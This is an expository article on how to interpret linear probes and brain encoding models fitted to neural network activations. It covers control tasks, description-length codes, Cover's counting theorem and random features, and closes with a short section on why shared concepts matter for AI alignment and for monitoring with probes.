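# What linear mappings from neural network activations can show about shared concepts

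## Linear mappings and the claims based on them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer has many units, and each unit produces one number, called its activation, for a given input. Researchers treat the activations of a layer with 1,000 units as a vector, a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A linear mapping predicts some other quantity from that vector by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding up the products, usually along with a constant. Researchers choose the weights so that the predictions match a set of known examples as closely as possible, without changing the network.

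Such mappings have two main uses. A probe predicts a property that people have labelled, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a picture contains an animal. An encoding model predicts brain activity. Researchers show the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal, then predict the recorded brain responses from the network's activations. In both cases, researchers often take a good prediction as a sign that the network represents a concept, or that it represents the world as brains do. The practice has spread quickly. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers on Google Scholar that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" up to December 2025, 447 of them from 2025. The hypothesis is that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of activations. Studies in the survey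 report such directions in language models for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, political perspective and truthfulness.

### Probes

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to work from 2015 that read grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that stand for words in a language system. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, brought the idea to image networks and supplied the name. Their probe takes the activations $h$ of one layer and computes

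$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights for each possible label, $b$ holds the constants, and the softmax function turns the resulting sums into probabilities. Nothing flows back from the probe into the network, so Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

A probe's accuracy reflects how accessible a property is to a linear rule, so probes on two layers that contain the same information can differ widely in accuracy. The pixels of a savannah picture already contain all the information about whether it shows a lion. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, later layers cannot add any. Yet probes on deeper layers were more accurate. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, probes had to sort test pictures into 1,000 categories. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of them, while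 a probe on the last block of layers misclassified 31%. The layers had discarded information and rearranged the rest so that a weighted sum could pick out the category.

Alain and Bengio also ran probes on a network with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. On handwritten digits, the random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so some of what a probe finds does not come from training the network.

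They used probes mostly for diagnosis. In one case they built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half, and the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal even though the whole network had learned its task. Their labels were the categories the networks had learned to output, so the question of whether a network "had" some further concept hardly came up. They noted that one could fit probes to any other label, and later researchers did so on a large scale.

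A probe is a function trained to predict a property from a network's activations at a given layer. In Belinkov's formulation, its score depends on the network, the probe, and the data used to train each of them. The score also depends on how the researcher defines the labels. Lee and colleagues describe a language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A researcher who had tried only the first pair of labels might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

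### Encoding models

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) made encoding models with neural networks prominent. The researchers recorded from 168 sites in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, including animals, at varying positions, sizes and angles. For each site, the researchers used linear regression to fit a weighted sum of network outputs to the site's firing rate on some of the images, then tested the sum on other images.

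They first did this for thousands of small networks, one to three layers deep, with randomly drawn filters. For each network, they measured how well a linear classifier (in effect a probe) could read the object's category from the output, and how well the output predicted IT. The two measures were positively correlated, at 0.55 across networks drawn at random and 0.78 across networks selected for categorisation, although the selection used no brain data.

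They then built a larger network that matched IT's accuracy at recognising the objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Explainable variance excludes variation in the response between viewings of the same image. The layer below the top was the best predictor of V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input, and predicted 51.7% of the explainable variance there.

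Any system that sorts objects into categories well might predict IT only because IT also sorts them. As a control, Yamins and colleagues constructed an imaginary model that had perfect category labels and no other information. It predicted IT better than chance but clearly worse than the network did, so the network's match with IT extended to differences between images within a category. They concluded that the need to recognise objects had probably shaped this part of the brain. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning in *Beyond linear regression*: if a network's features and the brain's responses agree up to a linear transformation, similar optimisation pressures may have produced both.

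### Fitting a mapping and scoring it

Most encoding studies fit their weights by ridge regression. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, write it in the usual form:

$$\min_W \; \lVert Y - XW \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ each have one row per image. $X$ has one column per activation, $Y$ has one column per brain measurement, and $W$ contains the weights. The first term is the sum of squared prediction errors. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the squared weights times a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses.

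The penalty is there because activations are often more numerous than images. Without it, many different sets of weights fit the known examples perfectly, measurement noise included, and most of them fail on new images. With a single activation $x$ and a single response $y$, both centred on zero, the solution is

$$w = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2 + \lambda}.$$

A $\lambda$ of 100 halves the weight if $\sum x^2$ is 100, but lowers it by only about 1% if $\sum x^2$ is 10,000. The same holds with many activations: ridge regression barely shrinks the weights along directions in which activations vary a lot, and greatly shrinks those along directions in which they vary little. It therefore favours whatever varies most in the network's activations, and the result depends on the choice of $\lambda$. Raugel and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 100 million.

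A fair score comes from held-out data, images that played no part in the fitting. Raugel and colleagues split their images five ways, so that each part served in turn as the test set. Two measures are common. The coefficient of determination compares the prediction errors with the spread of the responses $y$ around their mean:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

$R^2$ is 1 for a perfect prediction $\hat{y}$ and 0 for always guessing the mean, and it can be negative when a bad model is tested on held-out data. The Pearson correlation $r$ measures only how closely the predictions rise and fall with the responses, so errors in the predictions' overall level and scale don't affect it.

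Neither can reach 1 on brain data, since a neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same image appears. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, point out that a correlation of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of noisy data or from a poor model of clean data. To tell these apart, researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach given how much the measurements vary between repetitions. One method is to average the responses to half of the repetitions, do the same for the other half, and correlate the two averages. If that correlation is $r_{half}$, the ceiling for a model tested against all the repetitions is

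$$r_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,r_{half}}{1 + r_{half}}}.$$

A model that scores $r = 0.5$ at two brain sites captures 25% of the total variance at each, but it may capture different shares of the explainable variance. If the halves of the data correlate at only 0.25 at the first site, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. Dividing 0.5 by 0.63 gives a corrected score of 0.79, which squares to about 63% of the explainable variance. If the halves correlate at 0.9 at the second site, the ceiling is about 0.97 and the corrected score is 0.51, or 26% of the explainable variance.

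Published scores mix these scales, which makes them easy to misread. Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, report correlations at about 65% of the ceiling for four regions of human visual cortex. Squared, that is about 42% of explainable variance, which is lower than the 48.5% reported by Yamins and colleagues. The ceiling is also an estimate, and when it is too low, the corrected score can exceed 1. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* prevented this by setting a minimum ceiling of 0.3.

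Khosla and Wehbe trained their networks from scratch on the brain recordings themselves. These networks scored about as well as a comparison network that had learned to classify objects from a large image collection. Because quite different training led to nearly the same score, the score alone is not enough to identify which training a network had.

### Six things a good fit might mean

Belinkov notes that researchers have taken good probe performance as a sign of a representation's "quality" or "readability", the "extractability" of information, or how the network does its job, often without defining what they mean. It helps to separate six claims about a target, which can be a label or a brain response.

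| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Decodable | A linear map recovers the target on held-out inputs. |
| Learned | The trained network supports a better fit than the raw input and an untrained network do. |
| Specific | The fit survives when researchers account for simpler features that correlate with the target. |
| Prominent | The target accounts for a large share of the variation in the activations. |
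| Used | Changing the decoded information changes the network's behaviour as the concept predicts. |
| Shared | Two systems draw the distinction in the same way, including on new kinds of cases. |

A network can satisfy the first claim and fail all the others. Suppose a network is trained only to judge whether a photograph is sharp or blurred. A researcher collects pictures, half of which contain an animal. Most of the animals stand on grass, and most of the other pictures show rooms. A linear probe on one layer detects the animals in 90% of held-out pictures from the same collection, so the presence of an animal is decodable. But a probe on an untrained copy of the network also reaches 90%, because random layers preserve information about colour. When tested on empty meadows and cats on sofas, the first probe labels the meadows as containing animals and misses the cats, because it was detecting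 green. The direction it uses accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the layer, which mostly follows edges and contrast. Erasing that direction changes none of the network's judgments of sharpness. And since nothing in the network separates cats on sofas from empty sofas, it does not distinguish animals from everything else the way people do.

However, these claims do not form a sequence in which each one implies those before it. A network can use a property without having learned it. For example, a trained network may rely heavily on colour, even though an untrained network also passes colour information along. A property can also influence a network's behaviour while accounting for very little of the variation in its activations.

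Good experimental design can separate some correlated features in advance. Yamins and colleagues pasted their objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so that grass, for example, would not indicate an animal. This is rarely possible with natural films or text, so researchers have to separate the features afterwards. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) gives an example from people watching short film clips in a brain scanner. Labels for the objects and actions in the clips predicted activity in the high-level visual areas that respond to particular categories, as expected, but also in early visual areas that respond to simple patterns and motion. The labels carried information about motion because certain things tend to move in certain ways. When Dupré la Tour and colleagues fitted the labels jointly with a measure of motion,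 the labels kept their predictive power only in the category areas. The high brain scores of the language model GPT2-XL could also reflect correlated features.

Held-out testing does not remove this problem, because held-out images usually come from the same collection and contain the same correlations. Testing on new kinds of cases is more demanding, and the evidence from monkeys on such tests is fairly strong. In one analysis, Yamins and colleagues fitted their regression on images from half of the categories, and it predicted which images from the remaining categories would evoke similar patterns of activity in IT. A mapping that fitted only how each site responds to particular categories, such as faces or chairs, could not have done that.

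A successful mapping does not show that the network uses the information the mapping finds. As Belinkov stresses, researchers train the probe after the network and separately from it, and the probe's score does not take the network's own task into account. Similarly, an encoding model can fit brain responses without showing the mechanism that produces them. Raugel and colleagues predicted brain responses from a network's gradients, the correction signals that travel backwards through its layers during training. The gradients predicted brain activity well above chance and explained some activity that ordinary activations did not. If the brain learned by the same procedure, late layers should have matched its activity first and early layers afterwards. Instead, all layers matched best at the same moment, so the brain probably does not learn this way, despite the fit.

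### Why the question matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. People state their intentions in their own concepts, but a trained network uses whatever internal distinctions its training produced. Linking those distinctions to human concepts is called ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things a system uses to model the world. *Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, introduces the problem through an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers might define diamond in terms of carbon atoms, treated as basic objects. If the machine later discovered nuclear physics and began to model the world as protons, neutrons and electrons, its goal would refer to something that no longer appeared in its model.

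If networks and people share concepts, this becomes much easier. The activations would contain a distinction that matches "diamond", "honest" or "harmful to the user", and a probe trained on a modest number of labelled examples could find it. Developers could then monitor it or build a goal around it. Decodability is not enough for these uses, because a probe for harm that actually detects angry wording would pass every test on ordinary conversations but miss a polite message that persuades someone to make a ruinous decision.

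## How much a linear map can fit by itself

A linear probe on a layer with 768 units has 768 weights that the researcher can set freely to match the known examples, which is enough to fit many targets unrelated to what the network learned. The expressiveness of a mapping class, such as the class of all linear maps, is how many different targets it can fit from given activations. The information theorist Thomas Cover published an exact count for two-valued labels in 1965.

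### Counting labellings

Suppose a researcher marks each of $N$ items as positive or negative. There are $2^N$ ways to do this, and each one is a labelling. A linear rule fits a labelling if some set of weights gives every positive item a sum above zero and every negative item a sum below zero. Geometrically, a flat surface through the origin then separates the two groups. With $d$ activations per item, the number of labellings that linear rules can fit is

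$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k},$$

where $\binom{N-1}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things out of $N-1$. The formula assumes that the items are in general position: in any group of $d$ or fewer items, no activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Nothing else about the activations matters.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one item at a time. Take a labelling of $N$ items that a linear rule can fit, and add a new item. If one of the separating surfaces passes exactly through the new item, a tiny tilt puts the item on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise the new item's side is already fixed, and the old labelling gives rise to only one. Forcing a surface through a particular point uses up one dimension, so $C(N,d-1)$ of the old labellings double. Hence

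$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1),$$

and since a single item has two possible labels, repeated use of this rule leads to the formula.

With two activations per item, linear rules can fit $2(1+2) = 6$ of the 8 labellings of three items, and $2(1+3) = 8$ of the 16 labellings of four items. In general, they can fit every labelling when there are no more items than activations per item, and exactly half of the labellings when there are twice as many. With 768 activations per item, linear rules can fit every labelling of up to 768 items and half of the labellings of 1,536 items. A constant term works like one extra activation and raises these numbers to 769 and 1,538.

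The fraction of labellings that a linear rule can fit falls abruptly around the halfway point, and *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that it approaches a step function as the number of dimensions grows. By Cover's formula, a linear rule with 768 activations can fit more than 99.9% of the labellings of 1,400 items but fewer than one in 10,000 of the labellings of 1,700.

Encoding models are just as flexible. If 700 pictures have linearly independent activation vectors, a weighted sum of the activations can exactly reproduce any list of 700 numbers, whether they are a neuron's firing rates or random numbers.

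Cover's count for the full number of units is an upper limit, and real activations usually allow somewhat fewer separable labellings. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) prove that fewer labellings are separable when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, where general position usually fails. In the simplest case, all the activation vectors lie in a subspace, such as a 100-dimensional subspace in a layer of 768 units. Cover's count still applies there, with the dimension of the subspace in place of the number of units (*Statistical learning theory of structured data*, 2020). Häberle and Bölcskei also show that when data fall into several components, such as flat or curved sheets, most labellings are no longer separable once the number of items exceeds twice the dimension that the smallest component spans.

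Fitting arbitrary labels on training items does not help a probe predict the labels of new ones. If a coin toss decides each picture's label, a probe that fits 700 of them perfectly will be right about half the time on the rest. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained a probe to tell from the representations of two country names whether the countries share a border. They then repeated the training ten times, shuffling the labels each time. On held-out pairs, the probe was right 81–87% of the time with the true labels, depending on the language model, and about 50% of the time with the shuffled ones. The probe was a small neural network with 100 hidden units, which is more expressive than a linear probe, but testing on held-out pairs still revealed the memorisation.

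That only works if the test items neither repeat nor closely resemble the training items. If they do, a memorised label counts as a correct prediction. Overlap can arise because words recur from sentence to sentence, for example, or because brain scans taken a few seconds apart look alike.

### Fits that held-out testing does not expose

Even a test on new items can mislead, because a linear map may fit a target that the input determines but the network never learned. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and the target is their product $x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the inputs match and $-1$ when they differ.

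No linear map of the inputs fits this target. Any such map has the form $f(x_1,x_2) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, so

$$f(1,1) + f(-1,-1) = 2b = f(1,-1) + f(-1,1).$$

An exact fit requires the left side to be 2 and the right side to be $-2$, which is impossible. The map cannot get all the signs right either, because $b$ would have to be positive for the matching pairs and negative for the others. Predicting 0 every time minimizes the squared error and gives an $R^2$ of 0.

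We now add two units with fixed weights, $h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, -x_1-x_2)$. These are a standard kind of neural network unit, which outputs a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1+h_2-1$ | $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

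A linear probe on $h_1$ and $h_2$ fits the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, although nobody trained the units to compute it. The units supply the nonlinear step, and the probe only has to find the right weights for adding them up. Held-out testing does not help, because the probe has not memorised its training items. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two of 100 binary inputs, there are $2^{100}$ possible combinations, so practically every test item is new, and the probe is still right on all of them.

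The weights in this example look hand-picked, but random ones would do. Let each unit be one of four kinds, with equal probability: $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3 = \max(0,\, x_1-x_2)$ or $h_4 = \max(0,\, x_2-x_1)$. The product can be written as

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(2h_1 + 2h_2 - 2h_3 - 2h_4\right).$$

A probe can therefore approximate $x_1x_2$ by multiplying every unit of the kinds $h_1$ and $h_2$ by 2 and every unit of the kinds $h_3$ and $h_4$ by $-2$, then averaging over many units. The error shrinks as the number of units grows, because each kind comes closer to making up a quarter of them.

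The random-features theorem generalises this argument. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state and prove a version that builds on work from 2007. It has four conditions:

- The inputs come from a compact space. For inputs that are lists of numbers, this means a closed and bounded set.
- Each unit computes a function $\psi_\omega(x)$ whose parameters $\omega$ are an independent random draw from the same distribution, and its output never exceeds some number $K$ in size.
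- For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the product $\psi_\omega(x)\,\psi_\omega(x')$, averaged over all possible units, equals a continuous function $\kappa(x,x')$. This function, the kernel, measures how similar the two inputs are from the point of view of random units.
- Each target is a weighted average of all possible units, $z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)]$, and the average of the squared weights $\beta(\omega)^2$ is at most $R^2$.

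Suppose there are $k$ targets, and choose an acceptable error $\varepsilon$ and an acceptable risk of failure $\delta$. If the number of random units satisfies

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{k\,K^2R^2}{\varepsilon\,\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is a linear map from the units to the targets with a mean squared error, summed over the targets, of at most $\varepsilon$.

As in the example, the proof averages the random units, each weighted by its $\beta(\omega)$. For any input, the $d$ terms in this average are independent and each is correct in expectation, so the expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$ per target. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most its mean divided by $\varepsilon$, which gives the bound.

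In the product example, $K$ is 2 and an $R$ of 2 is enough. For an error of 0.05 and a 10% risk of failure, the theorem's bound is 3,200 units, which is very conservative. If the probe also has a constant term, twelve random units allow an exact fit more than 99.9% of the time, because the fit needs only both $h_1$ and $h_2$, or both $h_3$ and $h_4$.

The fourth condition limits the theorem most. Roughly, $R$ is small for targets that vary smoothly with the input, as represented by random units, and large for targets that change abruptly. Doubling $R$ quadruples the number of units required, and if a target has no finite $R$, the theorem guarantees nothing. Even when $R$ is finite, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable linear map exists, and a regression on a few hundred examples may not find it.

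Whether ordinary networks are wide enough for this to matter has to be tested. In a simulation with only two underlying variables, Kutluozen and colleagues could decode both almost perfectly from about 100 random units. But when they used 768 features from a real vision model, decoding still worked clearly better from the trained model than from a random one. So a good probe score can still be informative despite the theorem, but a good score on new items shows only that the target is decodable, not that the network learned it.

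### Control tasks

Repeated items are an especially serious problem in language, where researchers often train a probe on some sentences and test it on others that contain mostly the same words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words.

They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces a context-dependent vector for each word in a sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags such as singular noun and past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, roughly in proportion to how common each tag is, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. For instance, "love" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence.

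These tags have nothing to do with grammar, but a probe can predict them in held-out sentences if it can identify each word from its vector and has memorised that word's random tag during training. The highest achievable accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus whatever guessing adds for the others. The shuffled country borders were different because each pair of countries had its own random label, so nothing learned in training carried over to new pairs.

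The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer probes, small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They also tested a harder task, finding the word that a given word depends on grammatically, such as the verb that a subject depends on. The simplest probe for this task was bilinear, meaning it scored a pair of words with a weighted sum of products of their activations. The matching control task assigned each distinct word one of three arbitrary rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

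| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Grammatical dependency | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

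Adding a hidden layer to the probe improved accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on part-of-speech tagging and by more than 21 points on the control task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real task may come from the probe's greater expressiveness rather than from anything in ELMo. But a linear probe also reached 71% accuracy on the control task's random tags, which means it had memorised the tags of many words.

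The control score measures how accurate the probe can be by recognising words, not how it solved the real task. A selectivity of 26 therefore does not mean that only 26 of the 97 points reflect grammar. On the dependency task, the multilayer probes were clearly more accurate than the bilinear one, so the activations may contain some information about sentence structure that the simpler probe cannot extract.

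Hewitt and Liang also tried to make multilayer probes more selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced a probe's control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%, but reduced its accuracy on real parts of speech only from 97.3% to 97.2%. Training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to limit what a probe can learn, mostly failed to increase selectivity. With dropout, the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4.

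Multilayer and simpler probes made different mistakes. The multilayer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often tagged singular names as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes themselves combined separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name. If so, they drew a distinction that may not exist in ELMo.

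Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), as earlier studies had found. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the original word vectors, so a probe may do well there because it can easily identify the word.

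Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that accuracy on control tasks depends partly on the model's trained weights, even though Hewitt and Liang designed the tasks so that only the probe itself could learn them. They ran the part-of-speech control task on the language model GPT-2, then replaced all of GPT-2's weights with random ones and ran it again. Accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe, and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a multilayer probe.

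The drop was largest for probing via prompting, a method that uses no separate probe. Researchers place 200 trainable vectors before the text and train them to make GPT-2 itself output the right tags, without changing GPT-2's own weights. This method reached 74.5% on the control task with the trained GPT-2 but only 7.7% with random weights, barely above the 6.6% from always guessing the most common tag.

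The two usual checks on a probe therefore rank prompting and the linear probe in opposite orders. Prompting does worse on selectivity, scoring 19.8 on the trained GPT-2 compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But prompting learns much less on its own when measured by how well each method predicts real parts of speech from a GPT-2 with random weights. Prompting scores 13.1% on that test, about the same as guessing, while the linear probe scores 38.8%.

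The likely explanation is that training makes words easier to recognise from GPT-2's activations, which helps any method that memorises words. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's two layers already relied on this, so the finding does little to undermine that comparison. It does weaken selectivity as a way to rank probing methods, because a method can score badly for making good use of the information in the activations.

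Control tasks also don't rule out accidental fits, like that of the product $x_1x_2$. Their labels are arbitrary, so they measure how well a probe can memorise. A linear probe might do poorly on a control task and still fit a target that random units happen to make linearly decodable.

### Description length

Accuracy alone is a crude measure, since a probe may reach 97% after a hundred examples or only after a million. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed also measuring the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. They recast probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the network's activations for a set of items, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

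If Alice and Bob had the same probe, which assigns a probability to each possible label, Alice could send a label using $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A label with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a label the probe was almost certain of takes close to zero. With 45 equally likely tags, each label needs about 5.5 bits. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the message must also include it in some form.

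In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice avoids sending the probe by letting Bob train his own copy. She sends a first block of labels without any probe. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way to the end. For $n$ items with activations $x$ and labels $y$, $K$ possible labels, and blocks that end at items $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length is

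$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{m=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid x_m)},$$

where $q_{j-1}(y_m \mid x_m)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of item $m$ after training on the first $t_{j-1}$ items.

Suppose there are 1,000 items with two possible labels, and Alice sends the first 100 labels at one bit each. If a probe trained on those 100 assigns probability 0.9 to the correct label for each of the other 900 items, the remaining labels take 0.152 bits each, or about 137 bits. The whole message then takes 237 bits instead of 1,000. If the labels are random, the probe learns nothing useful from the first 100, and the message takes 1,000 bits or more. The message is short only if the probe learns quickly, so a probe that has to memorise thousands of separate words won't produce a short one.

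Voita and Titov's alternative, the variational code, charges for the probe directly:

$$L^{\text{var}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p_\theta(y_m \mid x_m)}\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the probe's weights, $\alpha$ is a probability distribution over them that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$ and gives the length of the message needed to send the probe. This message is shorter when the weights can be less precise. The second term is the length of the message needed to send the labels.

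Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control, using a probe with two hidden layers. The code lengths here are for the online code, in thousands of bits. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors before any context is added.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
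| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the random tags took 75% more bits to encode than the real ones, even though the probe predicted them more accurately. Accuracy alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the vectors represent an arbitrary list of tags better than they represent grammar. In the variational version, training also removed units that the probe did not need. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers of the probe for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags.

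Code length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0, eight had higher accuracy on the random tags than on the real ones, but all ten had shorter code for the real tags. Training with a different random seed could change which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

Of those two layers, layer 1 has the shorter code for real parts of speech, but layer 2 has the higher selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's experiment and the larger gap between its real and control codes. The better layer therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to know where parts of speech are easiest to read (layer 1) or where a probe has the least opportunity to rely on memorised words (layer 2).

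Description-length probes are still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), but they do not show where a regularity comes from. Given the units $h_1$ and $h_2$, a probe needs only a few examples to learn that $x_1x_2 = h_1 + h_2 - 1$, so the code is very short even though nobody trained the units to compute the product.

### Information or ease of extraction

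Control tasks and description length both rest on the idea that a probe should not do too much of the work itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject that idea. They argue that the purpose of probing is to find out how much information the activations contain about a property, and that the natural measure is mutual information:

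$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

$T$ is the property, such as part of speech, and $R$ is the representation, meaning the activations. The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left for an ideal observer who knows the activations.

Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. Its average cost per label on held-out data, $-\log_2 p$ as in Alice's messages, is the cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, and no probe can have a lower expected cost than the ideal observer. Therefore

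$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A better probe brings the right side closer to the true value. For English parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues estimated an initial uncertainty of 3.61 bits per word. A probe on the language model BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits, so by this estimate BERT's activations contain at least 3.38 bits of information about a word's part of speech. A weaker probe would have underestimated that information. So researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train, whatever its selectivity.

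Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction, because a probe can only learn the task from activations that contain the necessary information. They see nothing wrong with memorisation, since memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They also consider the control tasks unnatural. Each word has a single random tag, so a lookup table solves the task as well as anything can. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising.

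Their approach has an awkward consequence, which they were the first to stress. The data-processing inequality, which keeps the later layers of an image network from adding information to the pixels, applies to any function $c$ of the activations:

$$I(T;R) \ge I(T;c(R)).$$

The activations are themselves a function of the sentence $S$, so they cannot contain more information than the sentence does. If BERT also never gives two different sentences exactly the same activations, which is a very mild assumption, it is possible in principle to reconstruct the sentence from the activations, so they cannot contain less information either. Hence

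$$I(T;S) = I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)).$$

BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text, and so do those of an untrained network that gives different sentences different activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure only a property of the language. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, by their own definition, looking for syntax in such representations is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

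Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. For each estimate of how much information a model's representations contained, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, since in principle one can recover the word itself from BERT's activations. Yet on parts of speech, the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. So even with the best of 50 probes, the estimates depended on how hard the information was to extract as well as on how much there was.

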